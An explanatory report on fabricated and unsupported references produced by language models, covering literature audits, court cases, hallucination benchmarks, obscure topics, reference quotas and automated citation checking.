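Outside medicine the increase was smaller. The share of affected papers rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026, according to Columbia's announcement of the *PNAS* study, carried in Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Two experts reviewed 400 of the 1,135 flagged references and confirmed 85.8%, which suggests that about 970 of the 1,135 were fabricated. Most affected papers had one or two flagged references, but 27 papers contained more than a third of them, an average of at least 14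 each.

Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, reports that almost all the affected papers in the conference audit are from 2025, and half are from EMNLP 2025, the latest conference it covered. Nature (2026) describes what appears to be the same audit and says it covered nearly 18,000 papers, so about one in 60 would have been affected. Researchers who publish at these conferences work on language models and presumably use them more than most scientists do.

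Dead links should have little effect on the three larger audits, because their programs searched databases for titles instead of opening links.

### Why the estimates differ

The Cornell and Columbia teams examined PubMed Central but got very different results. Papers in the Cornell sample had an average of 51 references. If 0.27% of these were hallucinated, there would be about 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team at Columbia found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, about 27 times fewer.

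Topaz's program probably misses many fabrications because it only checks references with a usable identifier. The team had to leave out 23% of its roughly 126 million references. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the program can only catch it if a person or software has attached another work's identifier to it. One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* suspects that publishers' software often adds these identifiers by matching references loosely to real papers. The same reader described a materials science article with nine apparently invented references, including one by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", whose DOIs led nowhere, so Topaz's program would not have checked them.

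The team also had good reason to be strict. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in checking so many references. At 91% precision, about 360 of the 4,046 verdicts were wrong, or fewer than four per million references checked. A program that raises so few false alarms probably also misses many real fabrications.

The Cornell estimate could be too high if the normal rate of unmatched references has risen. It could also be too low, because the researchers accepted titles they couldn't trace if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited them. The true number probably lies between the two estimates, but they are too far apart for either to be a reliable total.

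The audits also differ on which fields have the highest rates. The Cornell researchers found especially high rates in computer science and the social sciences. In the *PNAS* study, physics had the highest rate, with 25.6 affected papers per 10,000, compared with 11.1 in computer science and artificial intelligence. That study only includes references with a DOI, which many computing conference papers don't have, so it may miss a larger share of the fabrications in computer science. The upward trend is more certain than the ranking of fields because all the teams found it using different methods.

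### How much of the increase comes from language models

None of the audits can prove that a language model wrote a particular reference. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) gives an example of a non-existent work on education that papers dated 2019 and 2021 cited, before ChatGPT was available. Paper mills, which sell ready-made articles to researchers who need publications, also invented references before they had chatbots. Topaz accepts that paper mills and changes in which journals are indexed may have contributed to the increase.

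Still, the evidence that language models are the main cause is strong. In the Cornell audit, papers whose wording had more signs of AI writing also had more untraceable references. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and the hallucination rate was 0.44. Authors who cited non-existent works had published less before 2023 than comparable authors (62% less on arXiv). The hallucination rate was highest for papers with one author or a small team. Less-published authors may know the literature less well, and smaller teams have fewer people to notice a strange title.

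Both teams found that the steep rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, and this delay is harder to explain. Topaz points out that a medical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. That accounts for about half a year of the delay at most, and it hardly applies to preprints, which appear within days. The Cornell researchers suggest that the rise came when chatbots gained search functions and AI research assistants began to produce references automatically. But Tay attributes almost all the fabrications to general-purpose chatbots that do not look references up. The audits cannot show which explanation is right, because authors seldom report which tool they used or whether search was switched on.

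李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that in July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the aging brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. Its authors had the correct PubMed identifiers, asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn them into formatted references, and submitted the result without checking it. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper whose author had used AI to find and understand sources and had not checked them before submission.

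Even people who check their references can miss a fabrication. Topaz began his audits after a chatbot put a non-existent paper into a commentary it was helping him polish. He knew about hallucination and had checked all the references, but the false one remained through several rounds of revision until a journal editor questioned it. References therefore have to be checked after the model's last edit, because even a request to improve the wording can change the bibliography.

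### Court cases

Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,022 court decisions by 5 September 2026. In each, the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, so the database leaves out inventions that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. It also can't be used to estimate what share of all court filings contain hallucinations. Charlotin classifies the errors as fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources or outdated law. One filing can contain several kinds, so 2,022 isn't the number of invented cases.

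Charlotin thinks the number of new cases has reached a plateau, partly because the tools have improved. The United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026 and only 526 in all of 2025, which is consistent with a plateau if the monthly number grew throughout 2025 and then levelled off. The first half of 2026 had about 96 cases a month. If the monthly number had climbed steadily from zero to 96 during 2025 and stayed there, 2025 would have had about 580 cases and the next six months roughly the same number.

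The half-year totals are therefore compatible with a plateau but don't prove one. Courts also take weeks or months to rule on a faulty filing, so decisions from early 2026 partly reflect how people worked in 2025. If the use of AI in legal work is still growing, a constant number of cases would mean that each filing is less likely to contain a fabrication. That would support Charlotin's view that the tools are better, though there would still be many cases. Keckley (2026) writes in *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability* that not a month passes without another lawyer finding a hallucination in a court filing.

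Better detection probably explains some of the growth in court cases. After the publicity around *Mata v. Avianca*, judges and opposing lawyers knew that a strange citation might be invented, and they now have software to help them check citations. The literature audits do not have this problem, because each team applied the same method to old and new papers.

People who represent themselves account for a large share of the cases in Charlotin's database. Many cannot afford a lawyer or a subscription to a commercial legal database, and a free chatbot may be the only help they have. They could look up many American decisions online for free, but they may not know how to read a citation or that a chatbot can invent a case.

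Lawyers have less of an excuse, and using more AI does not always help them. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a federal case in New York, a lawyer relied on three rounds of review by AI tools, all of which missed the invented citations. He kept filing faulty citations after the court raised the problem, and in 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a decision on the merits. Looking up each case once would have been more useful, because a second or third model adds little protection if it only judges whether a citation looks right, and fabricated citations usually do.

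### Whether the increase refutes the claim of a fix

The number of fabricated references in print depends on how many authors take references from a model, how often the model invents them, and how many inventions get past the authors and editors. In a hypothetical case, chatbots supply 5% of all references and invent half of those. If they improve until they invent only a fifth as many, or 10%, but now supply 40% of all references, the invented share of the literature rises from 2.5% to 4% before anybody checks. A rising count is therefore weak evidence about whether models have improved.

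Testing models directly is a better way to find out whether they still invent references. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Stanford researchers Queen and Zou repeated the experiments behind 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some others still did. Queen and Zou therefore classed the finding as "expired".

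A finding counts as expired when the trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less, so the typical rate of fabrication could still be as high as 11%. Individual models can also do much worse than the trend. The analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, and Queen and Zou found that hallucination in niche subjects had only weakened.

In a September 2026 preprint, also awaiting peer review, Topaz's team report a much less favorable result: 26 language models invented 55% of the medical references they had to supply. ChatGPT's rate in 2023 was also 55%, but that is a coincidence. The team's test used different prompts and a different selection of models from the more favorable test, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Evidently, though, only some recent models rarely invent references, and only for some requests.

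We can't learn much from the published papers about the best models of late 2026, because the Cornell data end in August 2025 and the two Columbia audits end in February and March 2026. With a delay of 100 to 200 days, a medical paper published in February 2026 would have been submitted between about August and November 2025. Its writers may have used a model that was already old, or a free version with search switched off. In UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, Topaz similarly attributes the rise since 2023 to the wider use of language models, including older ones.

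The audits show that nobody had eliminated every kind of hallucination by early 2026, but they don't refute the total claim, that developers can do so. They support the system claim, that search and automatic checking can remove fabricated references. Topaz's team found the 4,046 fabricated references with a program that looked them up, and a publisher could have run a similar program before the papers appeared. Topaz calls fabricated references one of the few integrity problems that software can detect before publication.

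But the system claim applies only to well-designed systems, and most users don't have one. In the *GhostCite* survey of 97 researchers, which Tay summarizes, 41.5% said they copied and pasted BibTeX references without checking them. If avoiding invented references depends on users switching on search and verifying every result, many will end up with invented references. Building the lookup into the product would be more effective than continuing to warn people to check.

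Delay also makes the problem harder to fix. Google Scholar lists some non-existent works because published papers cite them, and the Cornell researchers found that such entries had multiplied since 2024. Models may also learn the false titles from papers in their training data. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

### What institutions now require

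Existing safeguards were not designed to catch fabricated references, and they miss most of them. arXiv's moderators screen preprints for quality but don't systematically check bibliographies. Among 30,981 manuscripts they rejected, the hallucination rate reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts, so bad references evidently tend to come with other faults. Even so, the Cornell researchers estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got through. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv has since introduced sanctions for AI-related errors, which can include a one-year ban.

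Peer review does not reliably solve the problem either. The Cornell researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with the versions journals later published, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. In a July 2026 paper, Topaz's team found 37.2 fabricated references per 10,000 preprints on the medical server medRxiv, compared with 16.4 per 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. Both results can be true because the Cornell researchers followed only preprints that reached a journal. Journals may reject some of the worst papers while seldom correcting the references in those they accept. The people who write preprints may also differ from those who write journal articles.

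Many publishers now use software to screen references, according to the German radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with suspicious references to the author, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are suspicious. But PLOS, a large open-access publisher, was still exploring its options in May 2026. The *Science* family of journals uses automated checks and, according to a spokesperson, has not found any fabricated references in its published papers. This is encouraging, but it comes from the publisher itself, and if its tools missed a fabrication before publication, they could miss it again.

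Conferences mostly rely on authors to take responsibility for their papers. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, holds authors accountable for anything a language model writes in their paper and can reject a submission that breaks its rules. The audit of the language-processing conferences does not show whether such rules work, because it ends in 2025, when many of the rules were new.

Journals rarely act on fabricated references after publishing them. When Topaz's team audited medical papers, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of those affected. In the *PNAS* study, journals had retracted two of the 619. Editors also disagree about the right response. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of major medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that the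 threat of retraction would make people check. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health thinks the response should depend on whether the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees. He would correct a paper with one or two false incidental references, but he sees a surgery paper with 18 fabricated references out of 30 as a very different case. About 91% of the affected medical papers had no more than two fabricated references.

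Resnik and Topaz's approach seems fairer to authors who made a minor mistake, but somebody has to judge how important each reference is. Screening before publication largely avoids this problem, because the journal can ask the author for a copy of the work or a valid identifier.

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covered invented cases, because anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to confirm that a person has checked the citations. Penalties range from a warning or a fine to the loss of the case, as in *Flycatcher*. Fabricated citations keep reaching courts despite these penalties, although there might have been more without them.

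The clearest test of whether automatic checks work would compare the same journal or court before and after it introduced them, but none of this evidence does that. The comparison would need an independent audit that includes references without identifiers. Otherwise a journal could appear to have solved the problem when its software had removed only the fabrications that are easiest to find.

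## Obscure topics, where invented references persist

Abstention, search and database checks all work less well on subjects that few people have written about. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for sources on a small town's glassworks, which closed in 1890. The model's training data probably included the town's name and plenty of text about glassmaking, so it can generate a convincing title even if the data included no real source on the glassworks. A web search may find only a tourist page. The best source may be a pamphlet that a local history society printed in 1931. If no bibliographic database lists the pamphlet, a database check will find nothing, just as it would for an invented work.

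The models Rao and Callison-Burch tested made more mistakes on little-cited and recent papers than on popular ones, even though the user had named a real paper. A student who asks about the glassworks doesn't know whether any sources exist.

### Why a half-known subject is worse than an unknown one

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to subjects that don't exist and to real ones that few people know. Most of HalluHard tests longer conversations, but this comparison uses 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven sets. One set asks about invented research papers and another about real papers with fewer than 50 citations. Two more ask about artworks that are either invented or by lesser-known artists whose work local galleries have shown. The last three cover extremely obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science, such as the height of Mount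 Everbriar, which doesn't exist.

The questions about papers and artworks use the same templates for real and invented items, so any difference in the answers should come from the subject. One question asks for the DOI of a real paper on Covid-19 plasma donors that has six citations. Another asks who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", a paper that doesn't exist.

With both papers and artworks, the models tended to abstain when the item was invented and to answer wrongly when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues describe the gap as pronounced, though they published the rates only as a chart. They found no clear difference between the five fields.

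*Score Calculation*, from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, reports a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names. The best models gave a moderately or extensively hallucinated answer to at most one of the 200 prompts, while the weakest did so on about 65% of them. The best models can therefore recognize invented names reliably, at least in biology.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains some information about a little-known real name but nothing consistent about an invented one. The model therefore has a small chance of guessing correctly about the real name. If training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, it sometimes rewards guesses about obscure real subjects but never guesses about invented ones. The explanation also fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress a model's default refusal. But Fan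 and colleagues didn't examine the models' training data or internal activity, so their explanation is a hypothesis.

The experiment shows that models often fill in a missing exact detail, such as a DOI or the dimensions of a painting, when they should abstain. This matters for references, which consist of such details. But a model could recognize a work without knowing these details, so the experiment doesn't show that models invent whole works when they half-know a subject. The papers in the test also had fewer citations than the roughly 90 at which Niimi saw GPT-4.1 begin to recall references instead of making them up.

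Training can change this behavior. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with step-by-step reasoning than without it, especially on little-known subjects, but DeepSeek's models abstained less often when they reasoned. All the models abstained much more on the short questions than in HalluHard's long answers, so a user who asks for a literature review should expect a model to admit ignorance less often than these results suggest.

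HalluHard's programming questions show a similar effect of familiarity. GPT-5 without reasoning used a non-existent package or function in 28.7% of its answers about Python and 62.0% of those about Elixir, a much less common language. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 20.0% and 23.3%, so a better model can nearly close the gap.

The newest models in HalluHard date from December 2025, and I found no tests of references on obscure subjects for models from mid-2026 or later. The closest work is by Queen and Zou, who included models up to September 2026 and found that hallucination in niche subjects had decreased but not disappeared.

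### How the topic affects references

A more direct test is to ask for references on better-known and lesser-known topics within one field. Linardon (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, did this with three mental disorders in June 2025, asking GPT-4o for a general review and a specialized review of each, with at least 20 references. The specialized reviews covered digital treatments, such as therapy through an app. Researchers have run more than 100 clinical trials of these treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people fixate on imagined or minor flaws in their appearance.

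| Review | References | Invented | Real references without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 35 | 1 (3%) | 26 of 34 |
| Depression, digital treatments | 33 | 3 (9%) | 15 of 30 |
| Binge eating, general | 36 | 6 (17%) | 18 of 30 |
| Binge eating, digital treatments | 24 | 11 (46%) | 8 of 13 |
| Body dysmorphic, general | 31 | 10 (32%) | 3 of 21 |
| Body dysmorphic, digital treatments | 17 | 4 (24%) | 7 of 13 |

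GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, the least familiar of the three. Its real references also contained errors more often on body dysmorphic disorder, where only 10 of 34 were error-free, compared with 41 of 64 on depression.

Narrower prompts didn't always produce worse references. The share of invented references differed significantly between the general and specialized reviews only for binge eating disorder. Among the real references, the share without errors was significantly lower in the specialized review on depression, but significantly higher in the one on body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o also invented a smaller share of the references in the specialized review on body dysmorphic disorder than in the general one. That specialized review was the only review with fewer than the required 20 references,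 so GPT-4o may have avoided some inventions by stopping early, though one review isn't enough to tell. Linardon also cites an earlier test of Google's Bard, in which none of ten references on a broad psychiatric topic was accurate, while all five on a narrow topic had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors. A narrow topic is probably harder only if the model has learned less about it.

These results come from six answers by one model, which is now old. Linardon's significance tests treat the 176 references as independent, but errors within one answer may be related, and a second run could have given different rates. The low rate for depression is still hard to dismiss, since it appeared in both reviews.

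Web search did not solve the problem in a test on economics topics. Joy Buchanan and Olga Shapoval wrote prompts for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification of the field. More than 30% of the references from GPT-3.5 did not exist, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023). Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* reports that when researchers ran the same prompts on GPT-4o with web search in April 2025, at least a third of the references were not real. The model also drew on weak sources such as Investopedia, a financial education website, although the prompt asked for published papers.

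A reader on Twitter objected that the researchers had tested only GPT-4o, which was "arguably" so bad that the reader almost never used it. Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025) responds that people may come to blame users for choosing the wrong model, writing a poor prompt, or giving a language model the wrong task. The objection is reasonable, because results from one model don't show how search affects better ones. We also don't know how often GPT-4o searched, since models with a search tool don't always use it. And because the prompts cover all of economics, the results don't show how much worse search works on obscure topics.

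### When the prompt demands references

The wording of a request matters as well as its subject. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. A program then looked up the references in three databases. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims about concepts instead of inventing references.

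Davis and Mahmoud conclude that hallucination depends on how a task is structured, not just on how difficult the topic is. Linardon's results suggest that the topic matters too, since GPT-4o received the same instructions for all three disorders. Dropping the citation requirement isn't much of a solution, because an unsupported claim without a reference can be harder to check than an invented reference.

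Requiring a fixed number of references is particularly risky. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, researchers gave four models 144 academic questions and asked them to support each answer with exactly five references from memory. All four models averaged almost exactly five. A program could confirm 38% of Claude Sonnet's references, 24% of GPT-4o's, and less than 10% of those from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

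When the researchers also required recent publication dates, the program could confirm only 12% of Claude Sonnet's references and 2% of GPT-4o's. Both models still gave five references per question, and almost all had a date in the required range, which a model can always supply even without a suitable paper to cite.

Asking for more references isn't always harmful. When the researchers asked for eight references in a survey of different approaches, the confirmed share rose from 38% to 48% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9% to 2% for Qwen. Claude Sonnet could apparently cite enough real papers to fill a longer list. An obscure subject may not have enough real papers for any model to do so.

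The models in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also seem to have given as many references as requested. They had to supply 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. Always giving the full number would produce 50 × 8 × (5 + 10 + 15) = 12,000 references per model, and each model produced about that many.

The best counter-evidence comes from a test that let models choose what to include. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers against his own knowledge of his life. He is a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm and is not widely known. Of the 33 models in his full table, 13 made no factual errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two errors, Gemini 3 Pro made four, and Grok 4 made at least nine, including awards he never won.

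This shows that several frontier models can write about a little-known person without inventing anything. But Monperrus didn't ask for references or for any particular fact, so a model that was unsure of his birth date or doctoral supervisor could leave it out. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest answer and made no errors, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, which was eight times the length, and made at least ten. The test also covers only one person, who has left more public traces than most people because he publishes research.

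### When a failed lookup proves little

Bibliographic databases cover recent journal articles much better than old books, government reports, archival documents, local court rulings, or works in smaller languages. A non-English work may also have several English titles, so searching for one can fail even if the database lists the work. There seems to be little research on how often reference checkers reject real works for these reasons, but the consequences are easy to calculate.

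Suppose a chatbot gives 100 references on a mainstream topic. Ten are invented, and the database lists all but one of the 90 real works. The program then fails to find 11 works, of which 10 are invented, so a failed lookup is strong evidence of invention. On an obscure topic, the chatbot might invent three times as many references, and the database might lack 28 of the 70 real works. The program then fails to find 58 works, of which 30 are invented, so a work it can't find is about as likely to be real as invented.

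*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* shows that people, like programs, can't always tell whether a reference is real. The study's program labels a reference "unresolved" if the closest record it finds is neither a good match nor clearly a different work. People looked up 35 unresolved references in Google Scholar and DBLP. They judged 16 to be invented and 4 to be real, and could not decide about the other 15.

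Researchers deal with these doubtful references in different ways. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, started with 464 suspicious references and, after checking by hand for verifiably fabricated details, counted only 30 as hallucinated. Some of the 30 have a real paper's title but entirely wrong authors, so they are corrupted references in the terms used here. HalluHard counts any source its checking program can't find as a hallucination, which probably overstates how often references on obscure subjects are invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates only a total, so it doesn't have to judge individual references.

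A person can often prove that a reference to a journal article is false. When Linardon's team couldn't find a work in any database, they checked whether it appeared in the volume and issue that the reference named. This check rules out the possibility that the article exists but isn't indexed. A DOI can also show that a reference is false. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

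This doesn't work for the glassworks pamphlet, because it isn't part of a journal and there is no contents page to check it against. Local court rulings can pose the same problem. The checker that Liu and colleagues tested could look for a volume and page in published law reports, but an unpublished ruling may exist only in the courthouse files.

A system can avoid relying on failed lookups by citing only sources that it has found and opened. This is stricter than checking whether a database lists a work, and it would stop the model from inventing references, even on obscure subjects. But it would also exclude many real works that are not online, including the pamphlet unless somebody had scanned it.

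### Five sources requested, two in existence

Suppose the student asks for five sources on the glassworks and only two exist: a 1987 article in a regional history journal and the 1931 pamphlet. Only the article is in a database, but the local history society mentions the pamphlet on its website.

A model that answers from memory will probably give five references. Even if it gives both real sources, the other three must be invented or about another subject, which is a failure rate of 60%. More likely, it will give five plausible titles about glassmaking in the region, perhaps with the article's real author attached to one. The student can't tell from the list which are real.

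A model with search will probably find the article and may find the society's page. It still needs three more references. It could improvise titles from memory, as GPT-4o may have done in the economics study, or add general web pages. It could also cite real works about other glassworks in the region. Those would pass an existence check, but they would be unsupported citations if used for claims about this glassworks.

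Adding a checker can make matters worse if the system must still return five references. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 5% of invented references, and the system asks for a replacement after each rejection. Filling the three remaining places with invented works would take about 60 attempts on average (3/0.05). The student would then receive three invented references that had all passed a check. If the system tried only once for each place, it would accept an average of 0.15 invented references (3 × 0.05).

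A better system would be allowed to return fewer than five sources. Neither the student nor the developer knows that there are only two, so the instruction would have to be something like "up to five, and only those you can find". The system would find the article, open it and copy its details from the database. It would find no record of the pamphlet, but it could list it separately as unconfirmed and link to the society's page. Then it would report that it had found nothing else.

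That answer acknowledges that three sources are missing, but it doesn't prove that no others exist, because a poor search could also have returned only two. The system should report what it searched and that it found two sources, not that only two exist. If it had missed the society's page, it would have returned only the article, and the student wouldn't have learned about the pamphlet.

The developer can prevent the three invented references by removing the quota and checking the results. Finding the pamphlet and confirming that it exists is still an unsolved problem, because a model can't reliably distinguish a partly memorized title from an invented one, and no program can look up a record that nobody has created. The student may have to write to the society for a copy.

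## Real sources that do not say what they are cited for

A source can exist and match its database record but still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Suppose the chatbot finds the 1987 article on the glassworks and cites it for the claim that the works closed in 1890 because cheap imports had ruined its trade. According to the article, the works did close that year, but after a fire. The reference would pass an existence check, and a student who clicked the link and saw a title about the glassworks would accept it too. Only somebody who read the article would notice the error.

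*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, describes one report that claimed the UK's competition authority had closed its investigation of Amazon's marketplace in February 2024, citing the government's page on the case. The link works, but the timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November. Another report correctly put the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys at $35 billion, but cited a web page that had never existed. Checking whether cited pages exist would catch the bad Synopsys link, even though the claim it supports is true, but would miss the false claim about Amazon.

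### How a support check works

Suppose the chatbot writes, "The works closed in 1890 after cheap imports ruined its trade, and a third of the town's families moved away", with a link to the article at the end. A support check first splits this into separate claims about the date, the cause and the families. It then works out which source is meant to support each claim, fetches the text, finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the claim. A language model usually does most of this, and errors can occur at every step.

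Splitting a sentence can change its meaning. "The drug halved the risk in adults under 50" may become "The drug halved the risk", which the source doesn't support, even though it supports the original. *CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing research reports, therefore instructs its judge model to keep every condition, date, denominator and qualification.

It isn't always clear which claims a citation covers. A link at the end of a paragraph may belong to the last sentence or to all of them, so *CompareDR* has the judge decide from the context before checking the source. Source numbers could also get mixed up when several programs write a report together. In the systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, "researcher" programs each write a one-page note, usually with its own numbered list of sources, and a "writer" combines the notes into a report. Source 3 in one note is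 a different work from source 3 in another. The study warns its human annotators not to confuse the lists, and a model merging the notes could easily confuse them, attaching a real but irrelevant source to a correct claim.

The checker then needs the text, which may be behind a paywall. The judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) labels each claim "supported", "insufficient" or "contradictory", and must use "insufficient" if the page has no usable content, for example if it shows only an error message. This rule works for testing whether the checker could confirm the claim, but it puts an article the checker couldn't open in the same category as one that has nothing to do with the claim. A high rate of "insufficient" verdicts may therefore be partly due to paywalls.

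Even with the full text, the checker has to find the right passage. SAFE, an older program, reads only the short snippets that a search engine returns, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues built a better judge, which downloads web pages and PDFs, cuts them into blocks and selects the blocks closest in meaning to the claim. The selection is limited to about 1,500 words, still a small part of a long paper. The judge can therefore reject a sound citation because the supporting passage was not selected, or accept an overstated claim because it missed a restriction stated elsewhere in the paper.

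Whether a source supports a claim is often a matter of degree. Fan and colleagues describe a model that called SimpleQA a set of challenging questions covering diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference and most of the description were correct, but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time. HalluHard counts such a claim as a hallucination. *CompareDR* would call it partial support, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* puts weak support under "insufficient". Two checkers can therefore agree on what a source says and still report different error rates.

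A judge model may also accept a citation because information from elsewhere supports the claim. *CompareDR* avoids this by asking for separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. The claim about the price of the Synopsys takeover would fail the first test and pass the second.

Fan and colleagues tested their automatic judge against two postgraduate students, who took about ten hours to label more than 120 claims from ten answers. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of verdicts about whether the reference was right and 92.5% of verdicts about whether it supported the content. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of reference verdicts but only 87.9% of content verdicts, compared with 81.8% of content verdicts for SAFE. The judge is therefore as good as a person at checking whether a reference is right, but somewhat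 worse at checking whether it supports the content.

An error in about one verdict in eight can shift the measured rate considerably. If the judge marks 30% of claims as unsupported and all its mistakes are false alarms, the true rate is about 18%. If all its mistakes are unsupported claims it missed, the true rate is about 42%. Mistakes in both directions will partly cancel, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but differences of a few points between models don't mean much.

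### What search fixes and what it leaves

HalluHard's main benchmark has 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each answer, another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. The prompts require a citation for every factual claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer.

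They judged programming answers as a whole, because code rarely comes with citations. An answer counts as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The averages in the table therefore combine the share of hallucinated claims in three subjects with the share of hallucinated answers in programming.

| Model | Average | Medicine | Research | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
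| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without search | 60.0% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without search | 53.8% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* summarizes the best result as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases, but that figure also includes true statements with the wrong source. A claim counts as hallucinated if either the reference or its support for the claim fails. The questions were also meant to be hard. For example, half the research questions are based on papers with between 5 and 30 citations.

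Search halved Claude's average error rate, but Claude did slightly worse with it in programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law. The gains were largest in research and medicine, where the models were wrong about three quarters of the time or more without search.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately. Many claims fail both ways, since an invented paper can't support anything. The last column of this table is the overall failure rate minus the reference failures. This leaves the claims that have a correct reference but no support from it, which are the unsupported citations in the strict sense.

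| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Reference correct, content fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference failures for both models. For GPT-5.2, however, the share of all claims that cited a real paper correctly but were not supported by it hardly changed. The model cited far more real papers with search, and among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell only from 66% to 49%. For Claude, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

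Fan and colleagues suggest that a model may recall a paper's title but not its contents because titles appear all over the web, while the details usually appear only in the full text. Search could supply those details, but the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. For those papers, a model has to rely on the title, perhaps the abstract, and whatever it retained from training.

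This may also explain much of the difference between the two models. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could open and read. Claude's lower rate is therefore not clear evidence that it reads more carefully. A reader who needs the original research may find an encyclopedia article that supports the claim less useful than a paper that does not support it.

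If the PDF problem is the main cause, developers can fix a good part of these errors by giving models a tool that reads PDFs. Fan and colleagues think errors in detailed, cited claims are easier to fix than errors about little-known subjects. The newest models in their results date from December 2025, so we can't tell from those results how much progress developers have made since.

More reasoning had mixed effects. In law, without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, though the medium setting did worse than the low one. Claude stayed at around 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as they reasoned longer, which gave them more opportunities for error.

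In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates also rose as the conversation went on. A model's input at each turn includes its earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers, depending on the model, reappeared later. A user who spots a bad citation may therefore do better to start a new conversation instead of continuing. In programming, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

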